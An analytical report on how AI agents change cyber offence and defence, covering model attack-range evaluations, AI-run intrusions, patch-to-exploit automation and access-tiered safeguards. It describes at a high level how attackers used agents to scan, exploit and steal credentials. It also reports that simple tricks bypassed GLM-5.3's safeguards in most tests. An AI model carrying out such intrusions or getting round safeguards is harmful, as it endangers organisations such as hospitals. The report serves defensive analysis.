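| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
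| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but the two were almost equally good at evasion, so the newer model probably didn't succeed because of stealth. This is consistent with Zero Energy having no defenders, and it is the best reason to think that GPT-6 Astra would do worse against a network that people were monitoring.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was also hardened, but it had one important protection turned off and a faulty router. These problems made it easier to enter, which may explain why its result differed from Irregular's.

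Scores on known flaws can also mislead. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model by the technology company noze, notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. OpenAI then rebuilt the test from flaws found in the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones during training. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would handle a flaw that became public last week. That score is still worrying because an attacker can try another flaw when an attempt fails.

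OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

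### Intrusions that AI largely ran

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand ransoms. The criminal directed that operation closely. Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a more autonomous operation, which Anthropic had detected in September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

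Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. If that is right, and staff time was what limited the group, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The model sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret, which slowed the group down because people had to check its output.

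#### A zero-day written with AI

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that the company's threat researchers believe criminals developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who already had a working password skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Several criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the software's maker, and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began.

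Google has high confidence that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of language models. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which language models can spot by reading code and older scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that a model helped find the flaw, but doesn't prove it. People were running the operation, whether or not a model found the flaw.

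#### Thousands of passwords in six hours

Google's September report describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which agents did much more of the work. According to CyberInsider, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud computers and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, fixed errors as they arose and collected thousands of passwords and access keys. ITPro reports that planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours in total.

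None of the campaign's techniques were new, but the agents let one attacker work at a scale that normally takes a larger, better-funded group. The agents also ran on the victim's own computers, so their traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses and was harder for defenders to recognise.

The same report describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that tried to design an agent to observe a target and decide what to do next. Google did not see the group get beyond trying to build it.

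### Has anyone automated a zero-day campaign?

In that report, published on 8 September, Google said it had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that finds zero-days and uses them against real targets. Two months later, headlines announced the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Their primary source is Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (16 November 2026).

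The November case does not contradict what Google said in September about zero-days, because the flaws involved already had patches when they were attacked. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that a system Google named exploit_agent monitored popular web software for new patches, worked out from each patch what the flaw had been, wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. The attackers were relying on site owners who had not yet installed the fix. Accounts that describe exploit_agent as an autonomous zero-day campaign are therefore wrong.

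It is less clear how much of the rest exploit_agent automated. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. But in the sentence Otto quotes, Google says only that attackers used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping control of hacked websites, but their presence there is not evidence that an agent decided when to run them. Stolen data on the server show that the operation succeeded at least sometimes, and point mainly to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

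Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit patched flaws than to search for zero-days, because a patch shows where the flaw is. Most organisations take days or weeks to install a patch, so an exploit that is ready within hours works almost as well as a zero-day.

In late August attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a widely used print-management program. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Riley reports that four days after disclosure GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, followed a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise believes those attackers had also used language models to build their exploits. In one case they went from the first machine to control of the whole network within minutes.

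Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with about 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. AI may be part of the reason, but the count doesn't show how attackers found each flaw. We can't judge AI's contribution by counting exploits online either. Hundreds of supposed exploits for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, appeared within days of the patches in October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

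### What the NCSC has seen in Britain

The NCSC's view has changed quickly. In its May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, it considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. It also thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of states and other groups to break into networks. The second forecast has been accurate so far. The first is harder to judge because exploit_agent, though automated, was hardly advanced, and Zero Energy was advanced but only a test.

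*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as September 2026, there had been no rise in attacks to match the surge in patches. On 24 November, a week before its December warning, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been hit. These reports are consistent if the rise began in September and took a few weeks to show up in the agency's cases. AI-assisted attacks may also have increased faster than attacks overall, as agents replaced older tools.

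The agency blames "agentic offensive frameworks", packages of agents and hacking tools that companies originally used to test their own defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to better ones. The most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

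According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit known kinds of weakness and give a typical attacker only tools they could already get. But the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. The hospital may have had an unprotected account or a forgotten access key for years because no one had looked for it. An agent that checks everything can find it in minutes. The agency says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

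This makes the NCSC's November position more modest than its December one. The agents in British incidents did familiar things quickly, while the models in Zero Energy did original research. The gap probably reflects which models attackers can get, and it may close when open models catch up.

### What several agents add

Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that attackers are using groups of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. It is hard to measure how much of the benefit comes from the number of agents. The Illinois study compared a team with a single agent on the same flaws, and the team found more than twice as many. Much of that advantage may have come from giving each specialist a short task, because GPT-4 could not keep track of long ones. GPT-6.2 Astra can pursue a single objective for 15 hours, so a team might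 add less to it.

Attackers can add targets more easily than they can get deeper into one. If one agent can attack the hospital, a hundred agents can attack a hundred hospitals at once. They don't need to communicate, so they are more a crowd of separate agents than a swarm. At Zero Energy's median price, attempts on a hundred similar networks would cost less than $17,000.

Agents do benefit from cooperation when they share what they learn about one target. Google's May report describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used two frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security firm. One framework kept a lasting record of what it had found, which the agent could use to choose its next tool. The other divided the work among several agents, some of which checked whether the flaws others reported were real.

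Such checking is easier for attackers than for defenders. A defensive swarm needs independent evidence to decide whether a login is hostile, but an attacker can usually find out whether an exploit works by trying it. A failed attempt wastes some money and may trigger an alert.

### What people still do

Even in the most automated cases, people decided what the attack was for and set up the system.

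| Case | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | An estimated 80–90% of the work | Chose targets, approved important steps, checked results |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Helped to find the flaw and write the exploit | Planned the campaign |
| Password theft, September 2026 | Scanned, fixed errors and collected passwords | Set up the agents and their instructions |
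| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Found patched flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Built and configured the system |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | The whole attack on a test network | Set the goal and provided the starting connection |

These remaining jobs don't limit attackers much, because people can do them once and reuse the result. Instructions that work on one target will often work on the next thousand. Approving each important step, by contrast, takes up someone's time in every intrusion, and by November 2026 that job had disappeared from the exploitation stage.

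Staying hidden still seems to need human skill. The NCSC and Google both say that the current frameworks are noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect. An agent that tries every way into a system leaves a record of each attempt. A spy who wants to stay in the hospital's network for months has to avoid detection, so agents are more useful today for quick theft than for long-term espionage. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth.

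Criminals also have to turn access into money by negotiating a ransom, finding a buyer for stolen data and laundering the payment. AI can help with parts of this, but the reported cases include much more detail about how agents got in than about what happened afterwards.

### Why the public record is patchy

Most accounts of AI-run intrusions come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the company's November findings to a general audience and also promotes its AI defence product. Anthropic's reports on misuse are embarrassing for the company because its model did the work, but they also advertise how capable the model is. Security researchers criticised the espionage report for omitting the technical traces that would have let other defenders check it or look for the same group.

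Company reports also tend to announce turning points. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described "a new operational phase", in which attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that used AI while it ran. The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again emphasised productivity gains. Both reports can be accurate, since different attackers progress at different speeds. What agents did in each case shows the trend more clearly than companies' claims of firsts.

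Each AI company sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic can read what attackers asked Claude to do, but not what they did with other models. Google did not think the attackers had used Gemini, so it had to infer from the style of the code that a model had written the zero-day exploit. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

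AISI's tests avoid several of these problems. The institute sells no security products, it counted failed runs as well as successful ones, and it published a long list of reasons to be cautious. So far it has reported Zero Energy results for only one company's models, though it expects to test others.

The cases that become public are also biased towards careless attackers. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. It found the control system for another group's password-collecting agents the same way, and that system held more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Attackers who secure their servers and slow their agents down are less likely to be reported. The evidence that agents are noisy comes mostly from agents that defenders caught, so a hospital that has detected no agents may still have some on its network.

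## Can the defensive skill be separated from the offensive one?

Attackers have little use for skill in detecting and containing intruders, but they need the same skill as defenders to find a flaw and prove that it matters. A defensive swarm that does all these jobs is therefore dual use, though some of its parts are much more dangerous than others.

### Task by task

| Task | How much transfers to attack | What an attacker gains |
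|---|---|---|
| Scanning | All of it | A map of exposed machines |
| Finding flaws | All of it | A list of possible ways in |
| Proving flaws exploitable | All of it | A working exploit |
| Writing patches | Part of it | An understanding of the flaw |
| Spotting anomalies | Little | Practice at looking normal |
| Containing intruders | Little | Ways to disrupt a network, after taking control of it |

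An agent that can scan a network for defence can use exactly the same skill for attack. When the hospital's red agent probes the staff gateway, it sends the same requests an intruder would, and only the hospital's permission makes the probe legitimate. This adds little danger, though, because attackers have had free scanning tools since the 1990s.

Finding flaws is more worrying because it used to take rare expertise. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. An agent searches code for mistakes in the same way whether its user wants to fix or exploit them.

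Defenders have reason to write exploits as well as find flaws, because agents report more flaws than people can check. Anthropic had collected over 29,000 candidate flaws by October 2026, and people had reviewed about 6,000. A working exploit shows at once that a flaw is real and serious. Sometimes an input that crashes the program is enough proof, but the only convincing way to prove that a flaw lets a stranger skip the login page is to do it.

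One model can find software flaws, suggest fixes and write exploits. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model suggested fixes for the Firefox flaws and, in separate work on Linux, wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of a machine.

To write a good patch, an agent must understand the cause of the flaw, and that understanding also helps an attacker. The rest of the work, such as checking that a hospital's scan viewer still shows the right colours after the patch, is no use to an attacker.

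Skill at spotting anomalies is much less useful to an attacker. A detector trained on when one hospital's technicians log in is no use at a bank. An attacker can practise against a copy of the detector, as Masukawa and colleagues showed in simulation, but that is a reason to keep the detector secret. Containment mostly requires authority over accounts and machines, which an intruder doesn't have until the intrusion has succeeded.

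A swarm could detect and contain attacks using specialised software that has no offensive skill. The first phase of the UK's Cyber Shield concentrates on detecting and blocking attacks, so it is the easiest part to share widely. The two skills are harder to separate in a general-purpose language model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model to general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, removing the ability would probably also make the model worse at writing patches.

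### A patch shows where the flaw was

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see which lines changed, and often what was wrong with them. For example, if the new version checks the length of a message and the old one did not, an overlong message will probably cause trouble on any machine without the patch.

Attackers have worked this way for decades, and the exploit_agent system that Google found in November 2026 automated the process. Open-source software is more exposed because its developers often publish a fix in the public code before users can install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call this delay the patch gap. Their team at Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit the gap in the Firefox browser.

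KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes how researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published its security fixes as ordinary improvements. The researchers told the model to look for fixes that users did not yet have, then left it to work alone. It recognised which changes concerned security, chose which flaws to combine, and built a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

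This worked against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A Russian summary, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that the published fixes were not enough, and in every case the model also had to find an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's isolation. It also reports that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. So a patch gives a capable model a large part of an attack, but a well-protected program may still resist the attack.

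Disguising a fix evidently doesn't hide it, and keeping quiet about a flaw until the patch is ready may not work for long either. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose agents had only a rough idea of what a flaw concerned, yet found it before the patch was public.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) responds to the same problem. Anthropic usually gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different people's models increasingly find the same flaws. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Flaws in the hospital's software will stay secret for less time, and whether the hospital can patch them quickly enough is part of the larger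 race between attackers and defenders.

### Defences that break in

Some defences use an attacker's methods, entering other people's machines to clean them. The best-known example began in July 2003, when Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows and a Chinese research group worked out from the patch how to exploit it. The Blaster worm was spreading through the flaw 26 days after the patch's release.

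A week later another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and searched for others. Its unknown author had set it to delete itself in 2004. Nobody had authorised any of this, and the worm's search for new machines clogged networks with traffic. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it knocked out the US State Department's visa-screening system for several hours.

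Welchia installed the patch on many computers that needed it, but its author could not see the networks it entered, adjust its speed or call it back. A hospital might have delayed the patch because a scanner depended on the old version of Windows, and Welchia could not have detected that.

DARPA's HACCS programme tried to make the same approach safe. Before its agents could enter a network and disable a botnet, other teams had to find networks with hijacked machines, identify the software running there and produce exploits for it. An attacker does the same things, except for disabling the botnet. DARPA wanted the agents to enter systems without causing side effects, which Welchia's author had no way to ensure. DARPA had authority to do the research, but anyone using the agents on real networks would have needed separate legal authority to enter them. There is no well-known public case of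 a HACCS agent cleaning a stranger's network, so the agents' side effects outside the laboratory remain unknown.

US authorities have cleaned thousands of machines by narrower methods, with a court's permission. Since December 2016, a single judge has been able to authorise a remote search of hijacked computers in many judicial districts without the owners' prior consent.

Attackers had broken into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left behind small programs that let them return. In April 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI remove those programs from hundreds of machines in the United States. The FBI sent a command through each program that made the server delete it. The FBI didn't patch the flaw the attackers had used or look for anything else they had installed, so a server was still at risk if its owner did nothing more.

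Later operations followed the same pattern. In December 2023 the FBI removed malicious software from hundreds of home and office routers that Chinese state hackers had hijacked, and blocked the hackers from reconnecting. The block disappeared if the owner restarted the router. By January 2025 the FBI had also deleted PlugX, a spying tool, from about 4,258 US computers by sending it its built-in self-delete command.

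Officials reported no serious side effects from these operations. This is their own account, but it is plausible because the FBI tested its commands first and each one did very little. Unlike Welchia, the commands did not spread from machine to machine. The operations were also slow. The FBI got its Exchange warrant more than five weeks after Microsoft released the patches, which gave the attackers plenty of time to steal email. A swarm that needed a warrant for every clean-up could not work at machine speed. A US warrant also carries no authority over machines abroad, where a clean-up can become hack back between states.

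### Letting defenders go first

The other way to separate defence from attack is to give defenders a capable model before attackers can get one like it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eleven large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined as launch partners and used the model to secure their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access for this purpose. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects for flaws.

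The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, based on a survey of some of them. Anthropic's own search of open-source software added 5,500 by October. The company rates more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical severity.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public count leaves out flaws that partners find and quietly repair in their own products, so it is unknown how many of their flaws have been fixed. The public figures for open-source fixes are low.

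| Open-source flaws counted | Reported to developers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity, 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All confirmed as disclosed, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic's public ledger, 2 November | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
| Anthropic's tally as reported on 30 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The rows come, in order, from Anthropic's May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update, the Cloud Security Alliance, and two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*.

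The two November figures are hard to reconcile, but the higher one is more believable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Developers usually publish an entry when a fix is ready, so the ledger was probably out of date. Even if the higher figure of 12% is right, about seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed.

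Developers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so VulnCheck, a security company, makes the record look unfairly bad by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates. Its complaint about quality is stronger. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, but the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and had confirmed only six, all of low severity. That service sends reports without human review, so the developers have to check them.

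How quickly flaws get fixed depends largely on who owns the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a weaker public model on their own code patched over 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and Anthropic says some asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches to users.

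VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But that rate, 0.45%, is close to the 0.8% that Rapid7 reported for all disclosed flaws in 2025, and two cases are too few to show a difference. The count also doesn't show whether attackers ignored the other flaws because they were unimportant or because patches arrived in time.

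### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had earlier withheld a model, but in November 2026 it released a single underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both versions have the offensive skill, and the safeguards determine who can use it.

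Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that examine what users ask for and block dangerous work. Classifiers struggle to judge a task on its own, because a request to prove that a gateway's flaw is exploitable looks the same whether it comes from the hospital or an intruder. Anthropic therefore also checks who is asking. Its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a customer's systems, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards.

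The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 in each of the first two tiers on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber capability. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. So classifiers can separate some kinds of work, but once they stop blocking, preventing misuse depends on choosing the right customers and stopping thieves from using their accounts. The results don't show how much legitimate defensive work the strictest settings block, which matters more to the hospital.

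Other companies have similar schemes. OpenAI makes organisations register before they can use its most capable models for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive in June. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August and held it back from everyone else for two weeks. Z.ai then published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview take about two weeks to patch on average, so the delay gave defenders very little time.

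### Is a head start worth having?

A developer can't withdraw a model or monitor its use after publishing the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2, a model from June, matched a closed one from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 slightly further behind.

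Project Glasswing's head start over GLM-5.3 was shorter, at a little under five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. Fasano and colleagues published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports their main finding.

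The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, replied that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, because private use of an open model is hard to trace. A writer in Lawfare accepts that the models are dangerous but calls keeping them from criminals "an unwinnable battle", and wants governments to concentrate on improving security. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but it doesn't show that a delay is useless, since improving security takes time.

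The restricted model, Mythos, was probably well ahead of other models at building whole attacks, but less so at finding individual flaws. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its attack ranges. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. Axios also reported in June that researchers could find many of the same bugs without it. If so, attackers could find them too, and restricting the model gave defenders less of a head start than it seemed. But Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Anthropic's previous best model two releases earlier.

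Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to help. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, explains that Anthropic's programme exists partly because honest work, such as studying how several flaws combine into an attack, can resemble an attack. A security company can apply for access in advance, but a hospital that discovers an intruder at 3 a.m. can't wait for Anthropic to review an application. An open model avoids this problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Critics in the same article respond that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

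Access has favoured large firms as well. Starting with them was sensible because a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects millions of customers who never use the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* says the June expansion reached power, water and healthcare. But many of the new members make software, and fixing their products doesn't uncover a hospital's own forgotten access key or misconfigured billing server. Smaller organisations need someone to look for these problems for them, which a national programme could do more cheaply than two hundred hospitals applying separately.

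A head start of a few months is still useful. Serious flaws take an average of two weeks each to fix, so a well-staffed software maker can fix hundreds in five months, as Mozilla did in less time. Each new model can bring another head start, so defenders who always get the best model first could stay ahead even though no single lead lasts. But the flaws they don't fix remain after each lead ends. When GLM-5.3 became public, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were probably still unfixed and could be found with it.

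## Does automation help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain for their effort compared with defenders. Automation reduces the effort both sides need, so it shifts the balance only if it helps one side more. At the moment, it probably helps attackers more against organisations that are slow to install fixes, such as some hospitals, and defenders more where one well-staffed company controls both the code and the updates, as browser makers do.

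### The case for each side

An attacker only has to succeed once. If one attempt in a hundred works, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three hundred have a 95% chance. Agents make it easy to try many times, and most failures do the attacker little harm. A defender's mistakes are more serious, because a wrong decision can let an intruder in or lock out a hospital ward. Attackers also don't need anyone's permission, so they can try a new model the day it appears, while the hospital is still checking whether it may show the model patient data.

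The odds improve for the defender once the attacker is inside, because an intrusion takes many steps and the defender may only need to notice one. If an intruder needs ten steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching each, the intruder has an 11% chance of completing all ten unnoticed. This assumes the chances are independent, and detection only helps if somebody acts on the alarm.

Defenders also control the network they protect. The hospital decides which machines can connect to each other and what each account can open, while an intruder has to discover this by exploring. Software makers see their own code first and can remove flaws before release. The hospital can't do this for its gateway because it can't read the code, and attackers can read open-source code as soon as its developers publish it. But one patch protects every customer who installs it, so defenders benefit from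 each other's discoveries.

In Computer Weekly's interview *Ciaran Martin* (2025), the founder of the NCSC said that both sides scan for flaws, attackers to exploit them and defenders to patch them, and "that has to come out in our favour". He was more worried about who can attack, because the most dangerous capabilities used to belong to states with some sense of the risks of escalation, and AI makes it much easier to do something disruptive. Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, was also broadly optimistic, provided that defenders adopt new technology quickly. An audience of security professionals he had polled thought AI favoured the attacker, perhaps because they knew how slowly their employers adopt technology.

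Two American research groups reached cautious conclusions in the same year. Andrew Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed how AI could affect the balance between attackers and defenders and found advantages for each side. *Tipping the Scales*, by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that emerging capabilities could favour attackers. Both were written before any model had completed AISI's attack ranges, and the later completions make the CNAS warning look more plausible now.

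### What happens when both sides search harder

The idea that defenders can run attackers out of flaws has a mathematical form. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models two sides searching the same software. It contains N flaws, the attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is:

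E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender misses. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides put in the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

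When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side has found half of them, and the defender benefits after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the attacker gains at first from flaws the defender has overlooked, but a thorough enough defender eventually leaves no flaws to exploit.

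#### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if each further flaw is harder to find, or if both sides tend to find the same ones. Such overlap favours the defender, and in the extreme case, where equal effort leads both sides to identical flaws, the attacker has no zero-days.

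New flaws are a bigger problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appear. But AI also writes a great deal of new code, so new flaws may appear faster too.

The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws hardly helps defenders, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. A 2017 RAND Corporation study supported this, estimating that outsiders discover only about 6% of a stock of zero-days within a year. The model gives a similar result when effort is low. In the table's first row, the defender's ten discoveries spoil only one of the attacker's ten. But the RAND estimate describes people searching by hand. Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because different people using models increasingly find the same flaws,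 which suggests that overlap has risen.

The pattern also holds only if defenders can eventually run out of weaknesses to fix. They can do that with a program that doesn't change, but they can't rule out every way of deceiving a receptionist. Rapid7 attributed far more of its 2025 incidents to working passwords than to exploits, so even fixing every software flaw wouldn't keep out most of the hospital's intruders.

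#### Found is not fixed

The least realistic assumption is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once a defender finds it. Suppose defenders fix only a share p of what they find. While neither side has found everything, the formula becomes:

E[S] = A × (1 − pD/N)

If both sides search with equal effort and developers fix only a fraction p of the flaws defenders find, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side has found N/(2p) of the N flaws, instead of N/2. If p is below one half, that peak is beyond N, so more searching always helps the attacker. By late November 2026, developers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that rate, if there were 100 flaws and both sides found them all, attackers could still use 88.

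The 12% will rise as developers work through the reports, and it is an average across very different projects. Firefox may already be past its turning point, while a volunteer project with two developers may be far from reaching its own.

### The patch race

A finished patch protects only the machines that have it. A simple way to model the delay is to suppose that the share of machines still unpatched t days after release is:

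exp(−t/T)

T is the average time a machine takes to get the patch. After T days, 37% of machines are still exposed.

| Exploit arrives on | Exposed if T is 30 days | Exposed if T is 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 72% | 0.7% |
| Day 3 | 90% | 22% |
| Day 1 | 97% | 61% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of t to T. If AI lets attackers produce exploits ten times sooner, defenders have to patch ten times faster to keep their exposure the same. To get exposure below 10% by the end of the first day, T would have to be about ten hours. The NCSC's request in December that organisations patch within hours is therefore about right for exploits that arrive in a day, although it is hard to meet.

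For organisations that are slow to patch, though, faster exploits make less difference than one might expect. With T at 30, an exploit on day 10 leaves the average machine exposed for another 21 days, and an exploit on day 1 leaves it exposed for 29. Cutting T to 2 reduces the 29 days to just over one. Lohn and Krystal Jackson reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 paper for CSET. In their models, software that writes exploits helped attackers more than software that writes patches helped defenders, but installing patches faster could matter more than either.

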